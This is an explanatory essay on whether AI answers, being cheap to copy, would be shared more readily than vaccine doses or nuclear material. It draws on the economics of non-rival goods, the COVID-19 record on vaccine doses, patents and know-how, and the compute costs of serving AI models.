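# Whether AI Advice That Can Be Copied Freely Would Be Shared More Readily Than Vaccines or Nuclear Material

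## The argument that copyable answers are easy to share

A government that sends a million doses of vaccine abroad has a million fewer to use at home, because each dose protects only one person. But a government can share an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and still have it. For example, a health ministry that asks an AI system how to improve a malaria vaccine and gets a useful reply can post the reply online for every other ministry to read.

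The difference matters because states and companies have often broken public promises to share resources or their benefits. Many of those promises concerned things in limited supply, such as vaccine doses and nuclear fuel, so some people expect promises to share AI answers to be kept more often. Others reply that holders keep things back to stay ahead of rivals or to prevent harm, and that these reasons still apply when something is easy to copy.

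### AI advisors

An AI advisor, also called an oracle in the research literature, is an advanced AI system that people use to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They worried that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue flawed goals, and thought that restricting it to answering questions could be one way to limit the damage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle and a search engine as a partial one, but his concern was a system that could outdo human experts in every field.

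An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can still be powerful. Its operator could ask for the easiest way to reach some goal and get step-by-step instructions, or even the source code for a second system that carries out commands. Bostrom concluded that a very capable oracle would give its operator immense power, perhaps enough for a decisive lead over everyone else, and that the operator might not use it for the common good. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the chapter, includes among its main points that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. Building the system correctly therefore doesn't settle who can question it or read its answers.

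### Rivalry, excludability and the cost of a copy

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability, and both bear on sharing. The idea of rivalry goes back to Paul Samuelson's article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), which describes goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*). A year later he gave an outdoor circus and national defence as examples (reproduced in KEI's *Social Goods*). Economists now call such goods non-rival, and they call a good rival if one person's use takes it away from others.

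A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The economist Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, pointed out that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A holder can therefore often make a good excludable, as when a software firm encrypts its code or relies on a legal ban on copying.

These two properties give four combinations. A vaccine dose, like most things in shops, is rival and excludable, because only one person can get it and the owner decides who. In Romer's example, a parking space at a shopping centre is rival but hardly excludable, because policing it would cost too much relative to its value. The code of a computer program is non-rival and excludable. National defence is non-rival and non-excludable, because an army cannot protect a town without protecting everyone in it. An AI answer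 is non-rival. It is excludable, like program code, while its holder keeps it on a private server, and non-excludable, like national defence, once the holder has published it. Publishing it takes a moment, and the holder can rarely undo it.

Non-rival goods also cost much more to create than to share. To explain economic growth, Romer treated technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. Working out the instructions is expensive, but people can then use them repeatedly "at no additional cost". Their marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more user once they exist, is close to zero.

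Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as much engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive as a result, doubling everything would have tripled the storage it produced. In symbols, with A for the design, X for the factory and workers, and F for output, F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), while F(2A, 2X) is greater than 2F(A, X).

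If producing an answer costs C and sending each copy costs c, then serving n readers costs C/n + c per reader. If C is $1 million and c is practically nothing, the cost per reader is about $100,000 with ten readers and about ten cents with ten million.

Romer called non-rivalry an idealisation, because a design has to be stored on paper or a disk and copying it takes a little work. His point was that this work is trivial compared with the effort of creating the original. By contrast, training a second person to add takes as much effort as training the first, and someone who can add cannot be in two places at once. The ability to understand and use a written answer is therefore rival, even though the answer itself is non-rival.

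### The three premises

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom classed software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival goods, and expected that releasing them freely would let more people use them at low marginal cost. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues observe that software tends to spread more easily than physical technology. When they wrote, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1. They also cite a pledge in OpenAI's charter, which lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. An optimist can build the following argument from observations like these.

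1. Past sharing pledges broke because supply was short.
2. A holder can copy AI answers at no cost.
3. A holder who loses nothing by copying has no strong reason to withhold.

Therefore, pledges to share AI answers should be easier to keep than pledges to share vaccine doses or nuclear material.

Premise 1, a claim about history, fits vaccine shortages well on its face, but some broken promises fit only if "short" is read more loosely. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target. The others had the money but preferred to spend it on something else. Money is rival, because a pound that goes abroad cannot also pay for a hospital at home. An optimist can account for this by letting premise 1 cover any good whose transfer leaves the giver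 with less. Dennis and colleagues add that, because of the aid record, recipient countries would probably doubt new promises from AI companies and the states that host them.

Premise 2 is a technical claim. It is more clearly true of existing text than of replies to new questions, because each new reply takes computing power.

Premise 3 concerns how holders think. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, because the other two could both be true while holders kept every answer to themselves. A related moral argument appears in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, where Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments starts from a principle that people with quite different moral views can accept: anyone who can do a very great good while giving up little has a duty to do so. They hold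 that developers of advanced technology are often in that position.

One objection is that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that what matters morally is the cost relative to the gain, and that the gain here could be vast, though they acknowledge that some philosophers also count the absolute cost. Their argument is about what developers ought to do, while Premise 3 is a prediction about what holders will do, and a company may have a duty to share and still see strong reasons not to. But both the argument and the prediction depend on how much the holder gives up by sharing, and the cost of making the copy is only part of that.

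Premise 3 does not require holders to be altruistic. Bostrom lists several selfish reasons for giving knowledge away. A software firm may give away its program in order to sell advice and technical support. A laboratory may let its researchers publish in order to attract talented people, who want to build their reputations. If such reasons are common and copying costs nothing, even a mildly self-interested holder might share.

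### Two motives for withholding

Critics of the argument can grant premises 1 and 2 and deny premise 3. They do so on two separate grounds.

The advantage motive is the desire to stay ahead of others by withholding something. A holder who gives a competitor a copy of an answer keeps the answer but loses the lead, so on this view the holder does lose something by sharing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how a country that leads in strategically important AI may refuse to cooperate with a rival, even on safety research, for fear that the rival will gain ground. A leader with this motive may still share some things. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) lists benefits that the United States could probably share without losing its lead in AI. The list excludes unmonitored access to the best American models, which the paper classes as a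 form of "power-sharing".

For companies, the advantage motive comes from the same cost structure that makes copying cheap. Romer showed that if the disk-drive firm sold its drives at marginal cost, the revenue would cover the factory and the workers but not the design. To recover the cost of the 10,000 hours of engineering, the firm has to charge more than marginal cost, which it can do only if it can stop others from using the design for free. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) applies the point to information in general. Competition pushes the value of information goods towards a marginal cost near zero, so the incentive to produce them has to come from elsewhere, such as government funding, monopoly or secrecy. A company with development costs to recover may therefore see a reason not to share, even when the marginal cost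 is zero.

The safety motive for withholding something is that a recipient might do harm with it. A critic can accept that the holder loses nothing by sharing and still think it has a strong reason to withhold, since the victims would bear the loss. Proposals for wider access often take this into account. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, for example, combines the redistribution of economic gains and the transfer of technology with "non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities". Easy copying can even increase the risk. A recipient of vaccine doses can pass on only as many as it received, whereas a recipient of dangerous instructions can pass them to any number of people and still keep them.

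Both motives often favor keeping the same information secret. A method for breaking into computer networks is worth hiding from both rival states and criminals, and either motive could explain nuclear secrecy. Bostrom's worry about races to build advanced AI involves both, because a competitor that catches up by using published code may skip time-consuming safety work now that it has a chance of winning.

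### What would count as evidence

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two inventions that show that ease of copying does not by itself determine whether an invention is shared. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which promised to save many mothers and children in difficult births. To help their business, they hid the instrument in bags and under surgical drapes and kept it secret for more than three generations. In 1723 Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar device, demonstrated it in public and published the details, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. Unlike the Chamberlens, Volvo shared the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, by filing an open patent that let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. The belt has since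 saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Other people could copy either design once they had seen it. The Chamberlens kept their advantage over other practitioners, while Volvo gave up the one it could have had over other carmakers. The two cases support opposite sides of the argument, and they don't show whether holders of copyable designs more often share them or keep them to themselves.

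The most informative comparison for premise 3 is a single holder that has both a rival and a non-rival version of the same thing, such as a vaccine's doses and its recipe. If the holder hoards the doses while they are scarce but shares the recipe, scarcity was the obstacle, as the optimist supposes. If it keeps the recipe too, something besides scarcity stopped it from sharing. That inference is sound only if the recipient could have used the recipe. If the recipient lacked trained staff, the holder withheld something that could never be copied freely, and the case bears on premise 2 instead.

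Cases of sharing need similar care, because the holder may have expected to profit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release AI models openly, points out that release can win a company users, establish its product as a technical standard or undercut a competitor who charges. The behavior of a company that shares for these reasons is a poor guide to what a holder would do if it merely lost nothing by sharing. Examples of holders giving copyable goods to competitors without expecting such a return would better support the optimist's case.

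It is harder to tell whether a holder is withholding for profit or for safety, and the holder's own explanation does not help much, because a company could make the same public statement in either case. When an AI company restricts access to a model, it keeps its subscription revenue, its users' dependence and the data they generate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that these private benefits "remain whether or not restriction creates any security window". A security window is a period in which defenders are better placed because attackers lack the model.

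Holders' choices about particular recipients are better evidence of why they refuse to share. A holder that wants to stay ahead would probably refuse a trustworthy competitor, but it has little reason to refuse a dangerous customer who competes with no one. A holder that fears harm would probably refuse the dangerous customer and share with the trustworthy competitor. It would probably also share more freely as safeguards improve, even if it lost its lead by doing so.

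## Vaccine doses and vaccine recipes in the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic comes close to the comparison required for premise 1, because the same companies held both vaccine doses and the recipes for making them. States, companies and international bodies made public promises about both. Few people thought a poor country might do harm with a vaccine recipe, so the safety motive explains little of what holders did. The main remaining explanations are scarcity and the advantage motive.

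### What COVAX promised and delivered

In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and several partners launched COVAX, a scheme for countries to buy vaccines together and divide them fairly. Gavi, a partner alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, ran the purchasing. Eventually 193 participants joined. The richer ones were to pay for their own doses, and donors were to pay for those of 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

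*COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation for Gavi's board, found that COVAX delivered almost 1 billion doses in 2021. The donor-funded countries received 833 million of these, fairly close to the 950 million planned for them, but most arrived late in the year. About a third of the year's deliveries came in December, according to Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target* (Paton, 2021) reported in September that COVAX had already cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. The late deliveries mattered most in the poorest countries, which got 79 per cent of their 2021 supply through COVAX and had few other sellers.

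Rich states had meanwhile bought directly from the manufacturers. *Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Abbott, 2023) describes how they paid large sums in advance, often non-refundable, in return for priority. The European Union, for example, ordered 80 million doses from the American company Moderna in December 2020 and another 150 million in March 2021, each time with an option to double the order. At the end of 2020 COVAX had only two binding contracts, for 370 million doses in total. Its designers knew that rich countries would buy some vaccine outside the scheme, but, as Cooper and colleagues put it, they "did not anticipate the scale and aggressiveness" of this buying.

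COVAX also lost vaccine supplies from India. It was relying on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, and had paid it $300 million in advance towards 200 million doses at $3 each. The money was meant to build production capacity for poorer countries. In April 2021, during a deadly second wave of infections, the Indian government stopped vaccine exports, and most of what the Serum Institute made that year stayed in India.

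### The cost of going without a dose

Cooper and colleagues attribute COVAX's shortfall of a billion doses mainly to its inability to secure supply. The price of a dose was not the problem. COVAX paid $5.79 on average in 2021, with individual products ranging from $3 to about $6.75. At the average price, the missing doses would have cost around $6 billion, and by the end of the year donors had paid in $8.2 billion for the poorer countries. Money had been tighter in December 2020, when donors had paid only $400 million of the $2.4 billion they had pledged. Cooper and colleagues could not establish whether this slowed the early contracts.

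When a government gave away vaccine doses, its own people waited longer for theirs. Suppose a country receives 500,000 doses a day and uses them all as they arrive. If it sends 5 million abroad, everyone still waiting at home waits ten days longer. In general, giving away D doses when r arrive each day delays the rest of the queue by D/r days. A rich country could easily afford the roughly $29 million that the doses in the example cost, but ten more days without protection during an epidemic means extra deaths, and voters would blame the government for them. Gavi staff doubted that public criticism would sway rich governments much, given the political pressure on them to put their own populations first.

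The harm to a country from giving up doses can also change while the cost of producing them stays the same. Once everyone at home who wants a dose has had one, giving doses away delays nobody. If premise 1 is right about doses, governments should have become more generous at about that point, and they did. By the end of 2021 they had donated more than 900 million doses through COVAX, of which 470 million had arrived, almost all in the second half of the year. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) describes a surplus in 2022, caused partly by donations, that was large enough for COVAX to negotiate cuts to its own orders. COVAX had distributed nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, which was roughly its original target, two years late. Some of the donations were of limited use. Poor countries complained of doses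 close to their expiry date, and the Serum Institute destroyed between 100 and 200 million doses that nobody wanted.

Scarcity meant that countries that shared doses had to wait longer for their own, but it did not determine who would go without. The billion doses missing from COVAX's deliveries were less than a tenth of the 11.2 billion that people around the world had received by the end of March 2022. The world had enough vaccine to keep the promise if rich countries and India had accepted a somewhat longer wait, but they chose not to.

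Manufacturers, too, had a financial reason not to send scarce doses to COVAX. Pfizer charged COVAX an estimated $6.75 a dose and rich countries $20.85 on average, so each dose sold to COVAX instead of a waiting rich country brought in about $14 less. Cooper and colleagues suspect that COVAX's low prices led some manufacturers to give it lower priority. This motive depends on scarcity, since a company with enough doses for everyone could have sold to both. Contracts also restricted donations, as when the European Union needed Moderna's consent to donate Moderna doses outside Europe.

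### Patents, know-how and the technology pool

Part of a vaccine recipe is published in patents, and the rest is private know-how. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing a description of it, typically about 18 months after applying. Some know-how, such as the settings for a production process, is in confidential documents, and some is tacit knowledge that staff have picked up by running the process. According to Abbott, even in the new mRNA vaccines, which deliver genetic instructions to cells inside tiny particles of fat, a significant part of the technology came from patents older than the pandemic. Any manufacturer could read those patents, but it still needed permission to use them and the know-how to make the process work.

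WHO set up the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) early in the pandemic. WHO's *What is C-TAP* describes it as a single platform on which developers could share patents, know-how and data with qualified manufacturers anywhere. Nearly 45 states endorsed it, but contributions were voluntary. *Make pooling work to end pandemics*, a November 2022 study by the health advocacy group Wemos, found that a few research institutes had contributed but no private pharmaceutical company had.

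The Spanish National Research Council was the first to contribute to WHO's COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), in November 2021. In May 2022 the US National Institutes of Health offered 11 technologies, including the stabilised spike protein used in existing vaccines (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022). These were components and early-stage research, none of which a manufacturer could have produced as a finished vaccine. Medigen, a small Taiwanese manufacturer, gave C-TAP its first licence for an approved vaccine in August 2023, three months after WHO declared the emergency over. Its chief executive hoped to inspire others, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence From Private Pharmaceutical Company*. Before Medigen joined, the pool had attracted public bodies with no vaccine sales to protect, but no companies that had such sales.

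Vaccine developers needed help to produce at scale, so they did share their recipes, but under contract and with partners they had picked. Cooper and colleagues cite a count from early 2021 of 150 partnerships to transfer technology for COVID-19 vaccines. Companies refused to share through a pool, which is supposed to be open to all comers.

### Moderna's patent promise

Moderna is the most useful single case because it had doses, patents and know-how and treated each differently. In October 2020 Moderna (2020) promised that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against anyone making vaccines to fight the pandemic. Its president, Stephen Hoge, explained in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Won’t Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (2020) that investors had begun to notice that the patents might cover other companies' vaccines. On the same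 day, Doctors Without Borders objected in *Moderna's decision to not enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* (2020) that manufacturers also needed know-how, which the promise did not include.

In March 2022 Moderna (2022) changed the promise. It said it would never enforce the patents against companies making vaccines for the 92 poorer countries in COVAX. Everywhere else, it said that supply was "no longer a barrier to access" and that it expected other companies to respect its rights. That August it sued Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* reports that Moderna wanted damages for sales after 8 March 2022 and was not trying to take the two companies' vaccine off the market.

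Pfizer and BioNTech replied that the promise had protected them until WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023. The High Court in London disagreed in July 2024. Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) interprets the ruling to mean that the promise was valid and enforceable but ended in March 2022, 14 months earlier than Pfizer and BioNTech had claimed. The court itself described the promise in weaker terms, as "at most a temporary forbearance", in a passage quoted in The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*.

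As supply grew, governments gave vaccine doses away more freely, which suggests that scarcity had been holding them back. Over the same months, Moderna withdrew permission to use its patents from every manufacturer selling in richer markets. Scarcity cannot explain this, because one manufacturer's use of a patent does not stop others from using it. Moderna could fairly say that it had promised these manufacturers only that it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic. But if scarcity were the obstacle to sharing, we would not expect a company to share a copyable good during a shortage and take it back when the shortage ended. A better explanation is that Moderna valued its exclusive rights and suspended them because enforcing them in an emergency would have looked terrible. This also fits its permanent promise not to enforce them in 92 poorer countries, since it charged COVAX its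 lowest prices and had much less revenue to protect there.

### The decision at the World Trade Organization

Some governments tried to let manufacturers use vaccine recipes without the owners' permission. The World Trade Organization (WTO) obliges its members to protect patents and trade secrets, and during the pandemic a group of members proposed suspending most of those obligations for COVID-19 products. After long and bitter negotiations, members agreed in June 2022 to a much narrower measure, which relaxed the conditions under which a government can let a manufacturer produce vaccines for export without the patent owner's consent. They left treatments and tests for later talks.

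By then vaccine was plentiful, so the decision came too late to relieve the shortage. It also dealt mainly with patents, the public part of the recipe. Governments have long been able to override patents, but Abbott notes that national laws rarely provide a way to make a company hand over its trade secrets. This may not matter for a simple drug, because a competent chemist can often work out how to make it. Vaccines are harder to reproduce, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that waiving patents would generally not have been enough without the original manufacturer's help.

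Abbott found no evidence that any of the developers he studied had threatened a patent suit or tried to block imports during the emergency. He also found no manufacturer that had asked for a patent licence and been refused. Some manufacturers may have been too afraid of a lawsuit to try, which would leave no trace, but the record gives little reason to think that patents alone prevented many doses from being made.

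### Afrigen and the Serum Institute

In June 2021 WHO announced a centre in South Africa that would develop mRNA vaccines and train manufacturers from poorer countries to make them. Afrigen, a Cape Town biotechnology company, was to produce the first vaccine. South African manufacturers asked Moderna to share its know-how, including how to make the fat particles in its vaccine, but Moderna refused. It announced instead that it would build its own factory in Africa. The factory, later planned for Kenya, was to make up to 500 million doses a year, but Moderna put the plan on hold in 2024.

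Afrigen went ahead alone, using published information, and had copied Moderna's vaccine at laboratory scale by February 2022, less than eight months after the announcement. The public part of the recipe was therefore enough for skilled scientists to make small quantities. Making large quantities would have required a factory, clinical trials and approval from regulators, and Afrigen had no approved vaccine when the emergency ended in May 2023. Abbott doubts that South Africa could have produced an mRNA vaccine at scale in time even with Moderna's help.

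AstraZeneca, by contrast, agreed in June 2020 to let the Serum Institute make its own version, Covishield, of the vaccine AstraZeneca had licensed from the University of Oxford. AstraZeneca also passed on the know-how, and the transfer seems to have gone smoothly. By late November 2021 the Serum Institute had made more than 1.25 billion doses, more than COVAX delivered from all its suppliers that year.

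AstraZeneca also taught the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation (Fiocruz), a public institute in Brazil, to make the vaccine from scratch. Under their contract, sharing the recipe meant supplying living cells to start production from and staff to help set it up, as well as patents and written protocols. The parties signed the full technology transfer agreement in June 2021, a year after their first deal, and Fiocruz announced its first entirely Brazilian batches in February 2022. Brazil spent around $350 million on the effort.

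In roughly the same eight months, Fiocruz produced finished vaccine with help, while Afrigen produced a laboratory sample without it. The comparison is rough because Fiocruz was an established manufacturer that had already been bottling AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Afrigen was trying to make a newer and less familiar kind. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that know-how saves a good deal of time, and that a company that declines to provide it is withholding something valuable.

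AstraZeneca had reasons to share its vaccine recipe that Moderna lacked. Its agreement with Oxford committed it to supplying poorer countries, and it had promised to keep its prices affordable. Its partners were also unlikely to take its customers. The Serum Institute's business was built on selling cheaply to poorer countries, and the Fiocruz contract limited sales to Brazil's public health system unless AstraZeneca agreed to a humanitarian exception. State-backed developers in China and Russia also licensed their vaccines to many foreign manufacturers, with encouragement from their governments. This seems to have been at least partly diplomacy, in which the holder gained by sharing the recipe.

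The Indian case also shows the limits of sharing a recipe. AstraZeneca gave the Serum Institute everything it needed and COVAX helped pay for the factory, yet India kept the doses. The products of a recipe are rival goods even if the recipe is not, and the government of the country where they are made can block their export.

### The manufacturers' reply

Companies accused of hoarding knowledge replied that documents and patents were not what limited production. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, wrote in 2021 that the main constraint was the limited supply of raw materials. If he was right, new factories would have had to take materials from existing ones, and sharing the recipe would have moved production around without increasing it. Others stressed the need for trained staff and quality control.

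Failed and delayed projects at companies with their own recipes suggest that a recipe alone was not enough to deliver a vaccine on time. Johnson & Johnson developed a vaccine quickly, but its main manufacturing contractor failed. AstraZeneca had trouble starting production, Novavax struggled to obtain components, and the German company CureVac abandoned its first vaccine because it did not work well enough. Abbott counts more developers that failed to deliver on time than developers that succeeded, and thinks newcomers with free access to everyone's patents would have run into the same difficulties.

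Idle factories would be the best evidence against the manufacturers, but Cooper and colleagues side with the manufacturers on this point. They say that few companies could make a range of new vaccines to international standards, that almost all of those were already making COVID-19 vaccines, and that adding more would take large investments over several years. However, capacity could grow faster than this implies. The Serum Institute expanded within months of receiving money from Gavi and a recipe from AstraZeneca, and Brazil built a production line during the pandemic. Both started from strong positions, so a country without a vaccine industry might not have been able to do the same. But if companies had begun teaching more partners in mid-2020, when AstraZeneca did, some of those partners would probably have been producing vaccines before the shortage ended.

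No one knows how much more vaccine this would have produced. Abbott declines to estimate it because data on the global supply of ingredients, equipment and trained people were too poor.

The manufacturers' argument also has a gap. If know-how were useless to recipients who lacked materials and staff, sharing it would not have created competitors, and its owners would have had little reason to guard it. A better version of the argument is that teaching takes up staff time. An engineer who spends six months in Cape Town is not solving problems at home, so teaching is rival in Romer's sense, although a manual is not. That was a respectable reason to refuse in 2021, when every production line mattered. It was a weak one by late 2022, when factories were stopping for lack of orders, but still no large company had put a finished vaccine into C-TAP.

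### The Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, at the World Health Assembly. Under its terms on technology transfer, states are to promote and encourage the sharing of know-how "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. So in the next pandemic, a company in Moderna's position could again refuse to share its know-how without anyone breaching the treaty.

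States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits. Under the annex, a country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence, and countries would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that talks in September 2026 ended without consensus on several basic points, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and the rules for laboratories and sequence databases. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize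 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new deadline as May 2027, a year after the original.

The annex's negotiators treat a genetic sequence as something to exchange for vaccines, even though it is a text file that costs almost nothing to copy. A country that loses nothing by making a copy may still want something in return, particularly if it was among the last to get vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

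### How much scarcity explains

For doses, premise 1 is largely right. Governments kept vaccine while their own people were waiting for it and gave it away once demand at home had been met. National preference also contributed, since a fairer division of the same supply would have met COVAX's target. But this preference did harm only because doses were scarce. If a dose could have been copied like a file, India could have vaccinated its own population and filled COVAX's orders at the same time, and it is hard to see why it would have refused.

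Vaccine recipes are evidence against the premise that things are shared more readily when they can be copied freely. Shortages of ingredients and experienced staff explain part of what happened, perhaps most of it in the first year, and would have limited production whatever companies had shared. But they cannot explain why Moderna withdrew its patent permission from competitors in rich markets when supply recovered, or why C-TAP still had no large company taking part after the shortage had passed. Commercial interest is a simpler explanation. Moderna's vaccine brought in $18.4 billion in 2022, and the company has called its intellectual property an asset that pays for future medicines. mRNA know-how will be useful for making many other products, so a manufacturer that learned it for COVID-19 could later compete in those markets too.

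Governments could have made wider access to vaccine technology a condition of their funding. The United States had the leverage to do this because it paid for much of the development and placed enormous orders. But Abbott found no funder among his cases that required a company to open its technology to manufacturers in general. The US government mainly wanted vaccine quickly and let the companies keep control of their inventions, which served Americans well but gave everyone else no claim on the recipe.

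## Which parts of AI advice cost nothing to copy

Sharing a vaccine recipe in full meant handing over patents, manuals and months of an engineer's time, and the engineer's time could not be copied for free. AI advice is a similar mixture, so Premise 2, that a holder can copy AI answers at no cost, may be true of only some parts of it.

If a health ministry wants AI advice on improving a malaria vaccine, someone must have a model, which is a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). The ministry can use a stored answer that the model has already produced for somebody else, or ask its own question, which takes new compute (computing power). Its scientists then have to check the answer, and its officials have to adapt it to the country's clinics and budget.

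### Model weights

Model weights are non-rival, like any other file. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, has about a trillion weights. In compact form they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 people were downloading Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, about 6 million times a month.

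But Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" without machines to run them, further training and engineers to set them up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. A government elsewhere can download the same weights as a company in California but may still have to rent a foreign machine to use them.

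Bogaart and colleagues also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, another model with downloadable weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. The weights were free, but each attack cost about $1,000.

The weights of the best models are usually not available to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks trends in AI, put downloadable models about four months behind the best private ones in June. The companies that own the private models could copy them as easily as Meta copies Llama, but they choose not to release them. A competitor can still sometimes imitate a private model by training its own on the model's answers.

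### One question or 190

Suppose a hard question takes $10,000 of compute to answer, and 190 states ask it. If the holder answers once and posts the reply, it spends $10,000 in total, or about $53 per state. A 191st state could use the stored answer at no extra cost to the holder.

If the 190 states ask 190 different questions of the same difficulty, the total is $1.9 million, and answering each question leaves less machine time for the others. In general, if n states ask k different questions that cost C each, the holder spends kC, or kC/n per state, so the total grows with the number of different questions and hardly depends on the number of states. If the states' interests overlapped enough that they had only 40 different questions between them, the holder would spend $400,000.

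A large AI company could afford $1.9 million, so money alone would not stop it from keeping a pledge of this size. The delay may be a bigger problem. Suppose the holder's machines can work on ten such questions at once and each takes two days. The first ten states would have their answers after two days and the last ten after 38. If one of those last ten asked how to contain an outbreak that doubles every week, the outbreak would have grown about fortyfold by the time the answer arrived. The holder may also have its own work waiting. Letting all 190 states go first would delay that work by 38 days, much as sending vaccine doses abroad delayed everyone still waiting at home.

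How often different states need the same answer depends on the subject. Mathematics is the best case for sharing, because a proof that holds in Norway also holds in Peru. Much of vaccine design also applies across countries. An answer about the faults in one country's electricity grid is useful only to that country and perhaps to an enemy.

### How a machine becomes crowded

Even a newly generated answer can cost almost nothing to supply if the machine has spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why, using the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips.

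A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can read all the tokens of a question at once, but it writes its reply one token at a time, and for each new token the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory to the processors. Doing this for one person would be very wasteful, so the rack answers many people in a batch, and each pass through the weights produces a token for every one of them.

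Suppose each of B users in a batch sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Epoch AI estimates that the batch takes roughly 869 + 0.5B milliseconds or 1.5B milliseconds, whichever is longer. Moving the model's weights accounts for the 869 milliseconds, whether the batch has one user or hundreds. A batch of 100 users takes 919 milliseconds, and adding another 100 users makes the original users wait about 50 milliseconds longer.

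At around 870 users, the processors become the limit. Each further hundred users then adds 150 milliseconds, and the rack's total text output stops growing. The rack is close to non-rival until it reaches that point, but then becomes rival because each new user slows everyone else down.

The threshold falls from 869 users to 130 if each user sends 25,000 tokens, which is typical of an AI agent working on software. Epoch AI also estimated that all of Nvidia's newest chips together could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000. The per-user figures are for an ideal machine. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to real tests, the estimated output of a rack fell by more than a third.

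### Quasi-public and impure public goods

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classifies large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as quasi-public goods, which have some but not all of the properties of a public good such as national defence. In the paper's theory, each model has a "rivalry threshold", q\*, at which users start to get in one another's way. If Q people use the model, its non-rivalry score is q\*/(q\* + Q). A model with a threshold of 900 would score 0.9 with 100 users and 0.5 with 900.

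Zhang and Zhang average a non-rivalry score with two others, for openness and for the balance of benefits and harms to outsiders. Using data from 2022 to 2024, they give Llama 0.767 overall and ChatGPT 0.383, the highest and lowest of the five models they compare. Their non-rivalry score combines limits on use of the hosted service with counts of users or downloads. Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scores 0.30 for non-rivalry compared with Claude's 0.98, even though one person's use of a downloaded copy doesn't limit anyone else's. The score describes a hosted service and is a poor guide to what would happen if a holder gave the weights away.

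Tan and colleagues class the most advanced models as impure public goods or club goods, because a user needs private things such as compute and energy to benefit from them. They compare such a model to a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue is so large that most visitors can't find anything without paying a guide. The books are still public goods, but only people who can afford a guide learn much from them.

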